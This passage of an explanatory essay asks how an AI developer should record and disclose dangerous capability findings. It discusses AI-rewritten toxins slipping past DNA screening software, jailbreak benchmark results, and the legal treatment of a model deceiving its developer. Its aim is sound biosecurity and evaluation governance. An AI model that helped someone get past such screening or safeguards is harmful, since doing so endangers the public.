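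Keeping no record protects Harrow well against theft, because there is no file to steal. It offers little protection against leaks by staff, since four people can still talk, or against a court, which can question all four under oath. The training problem has a simpler solution, which is to keep the report off any system that feeds a model or a search assistant.

Harrow also has to guard the model itself, which is more valuable than the report because anyone who stole it could strip out its safeguards and ask it whatever they liked. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (safety rules online in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*) expects developers of the most advanced models to plan for outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to a million euros. A company that can keep its model from such a group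 can probably keep a report from them too, although an employee can photograph a page much more easily than copy a huge model. Any developer that says it can't protect one document should still explain why it thinks its model is secure from theft.

The lawyer's argument is strongest for the dangerous answers that the model got right, which are a small part of the report. Harrow could delete those answers and record only that two experts had judged them correct. A third expert could no longer check that judgment, which is a real loss, but the company would still have the date, an outline of the method, the verdict and the decision that followed.

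### What an unwritten finding costs

The engineers who would have to fix the model are not among the four who know. Somebody can brief them aloud, but they need details to build a filter that blocks particular kinds of request, and people forget details. They will block too little or too much if the briefing is vague. A detailed briefing lets more people in on the secret and still leaves Harrow without a reliable account of it.

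Nobody can check a remembered result either. When experts disagree about a model, as Anthropic's chemists did, a colleague can look at their written scores and ask why. Without those scores, four people at Harrow would probably remember a year later that the experts were unsure, and those who wanted to release the model might remember that the experts weren't worried.

Later staff will also repeat the work if the finding isn't recorded. Next year's team won't know that anyone ran the test, or won't be able to compare the new model with the old one. Experts will then elicit dangerous answers from a model again, creating more of the hazardous material the policy was meant to prevent.

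Finally, without a record, no one can show what the company knew and when. That helps a company that ignored a warning, but a company that acted on one within a day can't prove it. The EU Code similarly says that by the time a developer notices a serious incident, the information that might explain it is often scattered, overwritten or lost, so developers have to document it beforehand.

### Is the record dangerous to strangers or to the company?

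A record of how to make a weapon endangers the public, while a record that on 3 March the biologist advised delaying the release, and that on 4 March the chief executive overruled her, endangers only Harrow. Worrying about one danger or the other leads to different deletions, so it helps to ask the lawyer what she wants left out. If she would accept a file that keeps the dates and the advice but omits the model's answers, she is probably worried about the public, but if she objects to the dates and the advice, she is worried about a lawsuit.

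Fear of a lawsuit can be legitimate. A company that tests carefully and records everything creates evidence that a plaintiff can use against it, while a careless rival that never tested has no such evidence to hand over. The law rewards the rival unless it punishes failing to test at least as heavily as it punishes a company based on its own test records.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem, among others. Risk modelling means tracing how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm and estimating how likely and how bad the harm would be. Participants asked what would protect a developer, an outside evaluator or a government body that disclosed a dangerous scenario before anyone had a remedy for it. The paper warns that without protection from legal or reputational consequences, these parties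 "may have strong reasons to suppress information" that would help everyone else understand the risk. This warning is a judgment about incentives, and the discussion did not rest on a documented case of suppression. The warning is still plausible, because the people with the most to lose from a written finding usually decide whether to write it.

The participants suggested *safe harbours*, legal protections for people who report in good faith. They also wanted a trusted body outside government and industry to receive sensitive reports, and pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which they described as a response to companies' reluctance to share data directly with regulators. A safe harbour would need careful limits. Harrow would have less reason to avoid writing a report if plaintiffs couldn't use it as an admission of fault. But if the protection also covered the decision to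 release the model, Harrow could gain immunity for that decision just by writing a report.

Jackson and colleagues also recommend tiered disclosure, much as the Frontier Model Forum does. Tiered disclosure would reduce the danger to strangers, and a safe harbour would reduce the danger to the company. Harrow may need both, but it shouldn't cite the danger to strangers as a reason for a safe harbour.

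### What the law requires

Three sets of rules matter most to a developer like Harrow. California's SB 53, reproduced by the legal archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. New York's law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies from 1 January 2027. The governor signed the amended text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and their heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

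The EU Code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers who sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the whole Code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. The Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, though providers have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

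| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Summaries of a large developer's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same | A summary of the developer's report on the model, where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires one |
| Grounds for removing text | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with other law | The same | Keeping safety and security measures effective, and protecting sensitive commercial information |
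| Duty to explain removals | Describe their character and justification, as far as the reason for them allows | The same | None stated |
| What the government gets | Summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, normally every three months | The same | The full report on the model, with redactions only where national security law requires them |
| What the developer must keep | The unredacted information, for five years | The same | Documentation of its tests and results, for at least ten years after release |

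The state laws treat redaction sensibly. Harrow could black out a dangerous passage, but it would have to describe the kind of material it removed, explain why, and keep the original. The redaction must also be "necessary" for one of the listed purposes, though neither law requires an official to check this before publication. Those purposes include protecting both trade secrets and public safety, so readers need the justification to know which one Harrow is protecting.

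Neither state law, however, contains a general duty to write a finding down. A large developer has to summarise the assessments it carries out under its own published safety framework, so there must be some written record of those. If Harrow's biologist ran an informal test outside the framework, the duty to summarise would not obviously apply. A developer has to justify a redaction and keep the original for five years only when it removes something from a document it publishes, so Harrow would have neither duty for a passage that nobody wrote.

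The duty to report "critical safety incidents" doesn't fill this gap. California requires these reports within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, but only if harm has already happened or a model has deceived its developer outside a test in a way that greatly raises the risk. An alarming result in an ordinary evaluation doesn't trigger the duty on its own.

Both laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this ban would constrain Harrow more. If Harrow announced that it had no evidence of its model helping novices, while four of its people knew otherwise, the statement would be false whether or not a document existed. Both laws excuse a statement that a company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest company has a reason to keep records, which would be its best evidence of good faith. California also protects employees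 who report dangers, but New York's act does not, as the law firm Morrison Foerster points out in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. Even in California, an employee who reported an unwritten finding would have little evidence besides her word.

New York nearly closed the gap. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have required large developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and to keep that record for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The 2026 amendment dropped this duty, cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and removed the ban on misleading "omissions". It made the law stricter in one respect, because the original prohibited false statements only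 when a developer made them knowingly.

The original bill required developers to keep the test record but not to publish it, so they could have complied by storing it in a locked file. That weakens any defense of the change based on information hazards, even though instructions for repeating a weapons test are among the most dangerous things a developer could write.

The EU Code gives a developer much less room to leave a finding out of its records. A signatory's report must contain all test results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, along with how testers ran and scored each test and how they got the model to perform at its best. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The developer must give the full report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on sale, although the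 Office can accept an interim version for up to 15 business days. The developer must also record its key decisions about risk. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* notes that the AI Act also imposes documentation duties on providers of these models, so a company that refuses to sign must still keep records.

Random samples from a biological weapons test could be very hazardous, and these rules have one office collect them from every signatory, making it an attractive target. The Code relies on a secure channel and a legal duty of confidentiality to protect the samples. These measures may or may not be enough, but they address the danger to the public without letting the developer decide what the regulator sees.

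The three systems do less to ease fear of liability. Both states exempt the confidential reports from public-records requests, but neither promises immunity to a company that files one. New York's act expressly preserves existing legal rights and remedies. The EU Code recognises that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which is reassuring but much weaker than a safe harbour.

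### Nuclear secrets and the testing of Claude

US law treats information about nuclear weapons differently. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about their design, manufacture or use is "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to classify it. The government has argued that this applies even to information a private person works out from public sources. In 1979 it won a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The case therefore never settled how far the rule can bind private citizens.

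If a model produced a correct, still-secret detail of a nuclear weapon, its answer might be restricted data as soon as it appeared. Staff without security clearance might have no right to keep the answer, and they couldn't tell whether it was correct. Although a developer can hire biologists to write a biology test, it can't lawfully get the answers to the most important nuclear questions.

Anthropic dealt with this by letting the government do the testing. From April 2024, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the tests took place in a top secret environment, drew on Anthropic's partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and later moved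 on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading model in such an environment before. Firstpost reported that Anthropic disclosed no findings at the time.

The NNSA still needed to give Anthropic something it could use. The agency drew on a year of tests to list signs that a conversation might be about building a weapon, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. Testing the classifier raised a second secrecy problem, because the NNSA could not share classified information and Anthropic did not want to share its customers' conversations. Anthropic instead generated hundreds of artificial prompts from examples the NNSA provided. The agency then checked whether the classifier had judged them correctly, according to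 FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.

The classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right, so in a set of 300 prompts it would miss about 11 weapons questions. These are good results, but the prompts were invented and may be easier to classify than questions from a real customer who is trying to hide a purpose.

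They also don't show whether Claude knew anything dangerous. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who has a background in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. One reply is that a model might piece together something dangerous from public sources, as the government accused *The Progressive* of doing. The public can't tell which view is right because it can't see what the NNSA's testers found.

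The important point for Harrow is that the finding was written down even under this very strict secrecy. The NNSA must have kept track of its tests to draw up its list, and it gave the company a version without the secrets. A developer that thinks it can't safely hold a record might likewise ask whether someone else can hold it.

### Proving what a company knew without publishing it

Harrow may also want to prove in two years that it had a finding today, without publishing it. A cryptographic *hash function* makes this possible. It turns a file of any length into a fixed-length string called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody has a practical way to recover the file from its hash or to create a second file with the same hash.

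Harrow would proceed as follows:

1. It writes the finding in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It runs the hash function on the file.
3. It publishes the hash somewhere that records the date and that Harrow cannot alter, such as a newspaper.
4. It stores the file securely, without changing a character.
5. When a dispute arises, it shows the file to a court, a regulator or the public. They run the same function and compare the result with the published hash.

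If the two hashes match, the file existed word for word by the day the developer published the hash. The random number prevents a stranger from guessing the file's contents. Without it, if the file could only say "The model passed" or "The model failed", a stranger could hash both sentences and see which one matched. With a secret random number 256 bits long, the stranger would have about 10^77 possibilities to try for each sentence.

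A company could exploit the limits of this method. A hash proves that a document existed, but the document may be wrong or incomplete. Harrow could hash a reassuring report and an alarming one on the same day, then later produce whichever suited it or refuse to produce either. Promising to publish one numbered hash for every test would make both harder, because outsiders could ask for the report behind a specific number. It would also avoid a signaling hazard, since a company that published hashes only after bad results would reveal that the results were bad.

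Anthropic has used hashes in this way for software flaws. Its Claude Mythos Preview model found so many that more than 99% were still unfixed when Anthropic described the work, and the company said it would be irresponsible to give details of those. It now keeps a public ledger with a SHA-3-512 hash for each finding. In early November 2026 the ledger covered flaws discovered over the previous year. An entry has only the hash and a date until Anthropic has told the software's maintainers about the flaw. Anthropic adds details as the flaw moves towards disclosure, so outsiders can eventually check the early entry against what the company reveals.

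The hash doesn't prove the "date committed" in each entry. That date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company acknowledges that the date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can rely only on the day when somebody independent first saw the hash, for instance in an archived copy of the page.

This method suits software flaws because they usually no longer need to be kept secret once repaired, and anyone can then check the hash. Harrow's biological finding might never be safe to publish, so Harrow would have to show the file to an inspector with permission to read it. The method works only if somebody wrote the finding down on the day it was made and kept the file.

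## How can a dangerous capability be studied and reported without spreading the danger?

A published hash proves that Harrow has a finding, but it gives nobody else any information they can use. DNA suppliers, health officials and rival developers could each act on some part of what Harrow knows, so Harrow needs a way to tell them that part without making the rest public.

Whether a dangerous capability can be studied and reported safely also matters to the ethics of testing for it. The argument against looking depends on the premises that the knowledge would probably escape and that neither security nor repair could contain the harm. If researchers can obtain a dangerous result, keep it among people able to fix the problem, and later publish a version that helps honest readers much more than attackers, then those premises are false, and the hazard is a reason to test carefully rather than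 not at all. Microsoft's Paraphrase Project is one of the best-documented attempts to do this with an AI capability.

### A question about ricin

A laboratory that wants a particular protein usually orders the DNA that encodes it from a specialist supplier. Many suppliers screen orders with software that looks for similarities to known toxins and pathogens. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, he wondered whether freely available AI tools could redesign a known toxin so that the software no longer recognised it.

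The project is named after paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Two quite different chains can fold into nearly the same shape, and software that looks for familiar chains may miss the unfamiliar one. Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a protein engineer at Microsoft, generated thousands of rewritten versions of the poison ricin on a computer. Two large DNA suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, agreed to run them through their screening software, which did not flag them.

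The team now had to decide whom to tell. Its members reasoned that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment in a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. This is a sensible guide to secrecy, but it can't be the only rule, because some people with those skills might be hostile.

Horvitz and his colleagues privately shared the result with a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. A White House biosecurity official called it the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity, borrowing the software term for a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. The team then followed the approach software companies use for such flaws, bringing in the people who could write a fix and waiting to tell the public until the fix was in use.

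### How well did the patches work?

On a Microsoft podcast about the project, Wittmann said that the major screening platforms had patched the problem within a week or two. But a patch that catches rewritten ricin might miss other rewritten toxins, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins and 10 proteins from viruses. The team generated 76,080 sequences and sent them to four developers of screening software, according to *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), an article from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers.

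Before patching, the results varied greatly from one tool to another. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one tool flagged about 23% of the variants and that detection of ricin variants fell to zero in some cases. It puts average detection after the upgrades at 72%, but *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a scholarly review, gives 97%, and Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that about 3% of variants still got past.

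These figures probably cover different sets of variants. The team used software to predict how each variant would fold, and it cared most about those that seemed most likely to keep the original's shape and so its function. The 97% is probably the detection rate for those, and the 72% the rate for all variants, including many that would probably do nothing. If so, the 97% is the better guide to danger, but it still depends on software predictions of which proteins would work, because the team made none of them.

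Around July 2024, the team told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA suppliers, about the flaw and the patches. Its members had competed for years but already shared screening practices, so one announcement could reach much of the industry. Few dangerous findings can be reported to a single group so well placed to fix them. If thousands of hospitals had needed to make the repair, the team could hardly have kept the flaw confidential in the meantime.

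### Deciding what to publish

The team found the flaw and wrote the first draft in about a month. Wittmann says they then spent a year and a half to two years working out what the paper could include.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes consultations with government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full publication so that other scientists could repeat the work and build on it, while others urged restraint. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, recalled strong voices at both extremes, with some saying that nobody should ever share such information because an engineered flu could be catastrophic, and others that nobody could build defences without it.

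As a compromise, the paper submitted to *Science* left out some sensitive details and explained why. The peer reviewers asked for the details anyway. Their request was reasonable because they couldn't vouch for evidence they hadn't seen, but anything in the published paper would be available to everyone.

The solution was managed access, but before restricting any material, the authors asked whether publishing it would make an attacker's work easier, given that the design tools were already free to download. Much of it would not, and the version that *Science* published in October 2025 includes a good deal that they had left out of a preliminary version in December 2024. Alexanian said that protein designers had found even the earlier version more convincing than other papers on the subject, which often contained little data.

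IBBIS holds the remaining material in three tiers. One contains the rewritten sequences, which would save an attacker the trouble of generating them. A more sensitive tier adds the record of which sequences the screening software caught, which also reveals the ones it missed. The last contains the code that produced the sequences.

Researchers who want any of this must tell IBBIS who they are, their affiliation and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality. The presumption is in favour of access. Alexanian said that the designers had focused on what should disqualify an applicant, and that anyone IBBIS turns down will get a list of reasons and a chance to respond.

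The scheme also lets IBBIS declassify material when the risk subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS had to close. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for the storage and reviewing in perpetuity. This funding matters because a restricted archive that runs out of money will either shut out honest researchers or stop checking who is requesting access.

Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access for managing an information hazard. The American board that reviewed the bird flu papers in 2012 had wanted a similar system but had to vote without one.

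### Who guards the archive?

Managed access makes every later check depend on the organisation that grants it. IBBIS, which AIChE calls a "neutral third party", is only partly neutral, because its technical lead, Alexanian, co-wrote the paper, and Microsoft, which led the research, endowed the programme. A critic who suspected that the patches worked less well than reported would have to request the data from an organisation with a stake in the paper. If she got the data, the confidentiality agreement might limit what criticism she could publish.

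None of this is evidence that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, and its promise to give reasons is a real protection. It would also help if people with no connection to the research decided on requests from its critics, and if IBBIS regularly published how many applications it receives and refuses.

Restricting the data also does not restrict the tools that produced it. A skilled attacker could assemble a similar set of programs, and the authors recognised this when they asked how much difference publication would make. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a proposal from NTI, a non-profit concerned with weapons of mass destruction, to sort biological AI tools themselves into tiers by risk. This would block more attackers, but it would also require many more honest scientists to ask permission, and nobody can recall tools that people have already downloaded.

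Other scientists mostly welcomed the paper but pointed out its limits. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, Natalio Krasnogor of Newcastle University noted that turning a computer's design into a useful quantity of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money. Many of the designs might be impractical to make. So the paper showed that the screening had a gap, but not how many people could exploit it.

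The next year, some of the same researchers tested whether the patched software could recognise a rewritten protein from short pieces of its DNA (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). Two of the four tools could do so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on the originals. But all four still depend on some resemblance to natural sequences, and they would become useless if AI learned to design working toxins that had almost no such resemblance. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for software that predicts what a protein does, even when its sequence is unfamiliar. Wittmann and colleagues report that work on such software has begun but that none of it is ready to use.

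A more basic criticism is that better screening software doesn't help much if suppliers ship risky orders anyway. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* cites an exercise in which 36 of 38 suppliers, including 12 of the 13 consortium members involved, filled a risky order from a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. The Paraphrase team contained its finding well, but the finding concerned only one of several weaknesses in the defence.

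### Forty thousand toxic molecules

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, reported an earlier, similar result for which there was no patch. Urbina and one of the others worked at a small American drug-discovery company that used a model to propose new drug molecules, normally steering it away from toxic ones. For a Swiss conference on new technologies and chemical and biological weapons, the researchers steered it toward toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that scored above their threshold. These included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the model predicted would be at least as poisonous.

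The researchers synthesized none of the molecules. They published how many there were, how long it took to generate them, the general approach and the fact that VX was among them, but not a list of the new structures. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data hazard but accepted the idea hazard, because they wanted to warn other companies that had never thought about how their models could be misused.

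Waiting for a repair, as Microsoft did, would have made little sense here, because no company could send out an update that stopped every chemistry model from proposing poisons. The only available defence was to make many people more careful, which required telling them about the danger. The researchers also remarked that they could erase the molecules but not the knowledge of how to recreate them, so deleting the files could not restore the situation before the experiment.

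Their choice made the result less credible. The alarming figure of forty thousand is a count of predictions, and readers of the article can't tell how many of the molecules a chemist could make or how many would be as toxic as the model predicted. The tiered access at IBBIS lets vetted researchers investigate similar doubts about the rewritten proteins.

### Testing on something harmless

Researchers can also avoid producing dangerous material by setting a harmless task that requires the same skills. Wittmann and colleagues describe another group of protein design experiments, in which researchers made AI-rewritten versions of benign proteins in a laboratory to see whether they still worked. The results suggested that current tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that both keeps its function and differs enough to get past the patched software. The experiments partly answered Krasnogor's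 doubt without producing a toxin.

Turner quotes a more ambitious example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, asked the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and then design checks on its own work. The task would have taken weeks in a real laboratory. The model had to plan the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without human guidance once it had started.

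If Harrow used a test like this, it could publish nearly everything, including the task, the model's answers and its errors. But the meaning of the result would be less certain, because drawing conclusions about weapons from it requires several inferences. Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real laboratory, where equipment fails in ways no programmer anticipated. A method that works on a harmless organism may not work on a dangerous one. The simulation also assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility, which an amateur wouldn't have. These differences suggest a high score would overstate the danger from a novice. But a low score might understate it, because a model that is poor at running a whole laboratory could still give a person excellent advice about the one step they were stuck on.

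OpenAI acknowledges that it has no threshold yet for how much help on this test would be worrying. Until it has one, the scores can show that one model is better than another at laboratory work, but not that either is dangerous.

Creativity is harder still to test by proxy. OpenAI also measures whether the model can invent new methods for ordinary problems in computational biology, on the theory that scientific originality could lead to unforeseen threats. The link is plausible, but skill at predicting how enzymes behave might have little to do with imagining weapons. OpenAI is unusually well placed to check, because it also had two experts test the model's ideas about threats directly. It could run both kinds of test on several models and see whether results on the harmless test predict results on the dangerous one.

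But it might have to keep that comparison private. To show that a stand-in is realistic, a company has to explain which parts of the dangerous task it resembles, and a full explanation would point an attacker to those parts. Harrow could publish a harmless test and its results, and have a government laboratory confirm in general terms that the test is a fair substitute. Readers would then have to trust the laboratory on the most important inference.

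### Scores without the questions

If a stand-in won't work, evaluators can run the real test and publish a summary. SecureBio did this with GPT-6.2 Astra. Its public summary, published in December 2026, describes each main test in a sentence or so and gives the scores, but leaves out the dangerous questions and the model's answers to them. An early version of the model scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts. Readers can learn from this score that the model is very good at virology without learning how to do the work themselves.

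The timing of disclosure also protected the public. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and gave OpenAI its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied a version that refused long before outsiders read about the missing refusals.

A summary depends heavily on choices that a reader may not notice, such as how to treat refusals, which made a large difference in OpenAI's own laboratory test. SecureBio explains that its scores leave out every question the model refused to answer. This is a reasonable way to estimate what the model knows, but not how much an ordinary customer could get out of it.

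Summaries can also leave out what a defender needs. On SecureBio's test of getting orders past commercial DNA screening, a version of Astra without safeguards scored 69.8%, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8%. The score alone can help a government decide how worried to be, but a DNA supplier would also want to know which orders got through and why. An attacker would want the same details, so the supplier needs to get them in a private briefing.

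Readers who can't see the questions have to trust whoever chose them. They have some reason to trust SecureBio, because it kept control of its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model. SecureBio also published a longer technical report that compares its work with an outside standard for independent assessments. A developer's summary of its own test is less reassuring, because the people choosing which figures to report also want to sell the model.

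### Averages across several models

Pooling hides the results of individual models in an average. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers that develops AI tests, pooled some of the results in a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight models that anyone can download. They gave the models 24 harmful requests in each of eleven categories, such as violent crime, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, each both plainly worded and disguised by known jailbreaks.

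The eight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of the plain requests and 18.65% of the disguised ones, an increase of 7.57 percentage points. MLCommons published this increase for each model, but it gave the results for each category and each type of jailbreak only as averages across the models. It also withheld the prompts, the code and the specific jailbreaks. An attacker can therefore learn that jailbreaks work fairly well on questions about weapons, but not which model is most vulnerable to them on those questions. This secrecy matters more than it would for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because nobody can fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

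An average can hide large differences between models. If seven models gave unsafe answers about weapons 10% of the time and the eighth did so 66% of the time, the average would be 17%, the same as if all eight were at 17%. The overall results have this problem. The published average increase was 7.57 points, but the increase averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, so it must have averaged close to zero for the five larger ones. A hospital choosing among the eight could not find out which was worst on self-harm.

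In this release, MLCommons withheld the detailed figures partly because of the danger, but mainly because it couldn't provide suitable margins of error. It had adopted a member organisation's suggestion that results this sensitive should include them, then found that it couldn't meet that rule. The AI system that judged the answers made more mistakes than MLCommons considered acceptable. It also gave only a yes or a no, so MLCommons couldn't include the judge's uncertainty in a margin of error.

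The small number of requests also made the results less precise. If a model's true rate of unsafe answers is 20%, a test with 24 unrelated requests could easily produce anything from 4% to 36%, a margin of 16 points either way. MLCommons got more answers by disguising each request in eleven ways, but versions of the same request are not independent, so the real margin is somewhere between 16 points and the 5 or so that 264 independent requests would give.

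This is a good reason not to name a model as the worst at something, but it differs from an information hazard because better measurement would remove it. MLCommons treats the two separately. It intends to publish figures for each model in most categories once it can attach proper margins of error. For indiscriminate weapons, it expects to keep publishing only averages, however precise the figures become, because the worst outcomes would be catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds attackers back. It had been equally cautious about child sexual exploitation, but now expects to publish figures for each model because child protection experts advised that these would help organisations that respond to such abuse.

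One weakness in the argument from imprecision is that averaging over eight models reduces random error but doesn't correct a judge's bias. Maple and colleagues found that AI judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. The same judge produced the averages and each model's overall figure, which MLCommons did publish, so a strict rule about accuracy would have cast doubt on those too.

MLCommons keeps the complete evidence for authorised auditors and researchers. One member organisation has already reviewed how MLCommons carried out the jailbreaks. As with IBBIS, everyone else relies on the organisation that holds the evidence to choose suitable people and let them report what they find.

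Harrow has only one model, so it can't pool results by itself. It would have to give its result to an outside body that also tested its rivals, and several rivals would have to take part. If the pool had only two companies, each could work out the other's score from the average and its own score.

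## How has the appeal to danger been used to hide inconvenient results?

Even if Harrow persuaded its rivals to join a pool, it would still hold material that outsiders could not see, and outsiders would have to trust its claim that the material was dangerous. Officials in other fields have sometimes asked for this kind of trust, or marked a document secret, when they were actually afraid of a lawsuit.

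### How honest people come to misuse the argument

Suppose Harrow's chief executive announces that the test report is too dangerous to publish. The report is the best evidence for his claim, but he can't release it without causing the harm he is warning about, so outsiders have to judge the claim without it. *Security Classification of Information*, a work on US government secrecy, describes officials in the same position, who claim inside knowledge and ask citizens to accept that anyone who knew what they know would agree with them. They may be right, but an official who was mistaken or lying could say the same thing.

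The chief executive also has a conflict of interest, since he would have to explain a bad result to investors. He may sincerely worry both about a terrorist reading the report and about the launch. Since both are reasons to stay silent, he never has to work out which one persuaded him.

A researcher who withholds harmless results because he thinks they are dangerous is unlikely to learn from experience that he was wrong, since no harm follows and his caution appears to have worked. If he publishes something that is dangerous, the consequences may be public and terrible.

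Bostrom observed that learning about human biases can lead people further into error by giving them clever arguments for explaining away inconvenient facts. His own typology of information hazards could have the same effect, because a manager who has read it can find a hazard to fit nearly any result he would rather not publish.

Bostrom didn't draw that conclusion about his list, but when he warned about special interests, he added that outsiders often have reason to be sceptical when insiders insist their dealings need protection from public scrutiny. In support, he quoted a remark about status and power by the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, whose argument goes well beyond that remark.

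### Kantrowitz and the cherished error

In *The Weapon of Openness*, Kantrowitz (1989) admitted that openness gives information to the enemy, but thought that in a long peacetime rivalry it strengthens a democracy more.

His main reason was that openness helps people correct mistakes. He distinguished *ordinary* errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from *cherished* errors, which powerful people protect because their money, prestige or political position depends on them. Critics in open science attack a cherished error in journals and at meetings, but in a secret project they have to win a political fight against their superiors, which may go to whoever has more allies. If Harrow's testers used a poor method that made the model look safe, their mistake would become a cherished error as soon as the company announced a launch date.

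Kantrowitz also thought that secrecy corrupts an organisation gradually. People see a colleague use secrecy to hide a failure or beat a rival, notice that it worked and that nobody punished him, and do the same. Because this takes time, he allowed an exception for emergencies. A new wartime organisation may recruit people who won't tolerate such abuses, and for a few years it can keep secrets and work well. He was convinced that the United States would have done worse in the Second World War if it had entered the war with a long-established system of secrecy.

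He acknowledged that researchers, including himself, start with a strong bias towards openness because they are rewarded for publishing. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, an online review of the essay, finds it plausible but criticises Kantrowitz for giving few examples and fewer sources. It also notes that private companies often develop successful products in secret. A commenter on the review added that the US National Security Agency had probably discovered an important code-breaking technique years before academics did, and that the agency shows no obvious decline after decades of secrecy.

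These are good objections to the claim that secrecy ruins every organisation in the end, but they are less effective against the claim that it protects cherished errors. A company that secretly develops a bad product usually learns of its mistake when customers won't buy it. But Harrow's customers would still buy a model that could also help a stranger make a weapon, so the market would not correct that mistake.

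### When exceptions become normal

One company's excuse can harm others through what Bostrom calls a norm hazard. A developer can publish bad results without standing out if it expects its rivals to do the same. But if it thinks they cite danger to hide theirs, publishing its own will make it look like the only company with an unsafe model. The convenient exceptions that Bostrom worried about can therefore spread from one company to the next.

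A claim of danger also becomes less believable each time somebody misuses it. Suppose that AI companies make ten findings a year that really are too dangerous to publish, and twenty that are harmless but embarrassing. If they withhold only the dangerous ones, a reader who hears "this is too dangerous to publish" can rely on it. If they also withhold five of the embarrassing ones and call them dangerous, the claim is true two times in three, and if they withhold all twenty, one time in three. This hurts a careful company with a truly dangerous finding, because readers will have less reason to believe its warning.

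### The crash at Waycross

On 6 October 1948, an engine caught fire on an American B-29 bomber that was testing secret electronic equipment. The plane crashed at Waycross, Georgia, killing nine of the thirteen people on board. The widows of three civilians who died sued the government and asked to see the Air Force's accident report and the statements of three surviving crew members.

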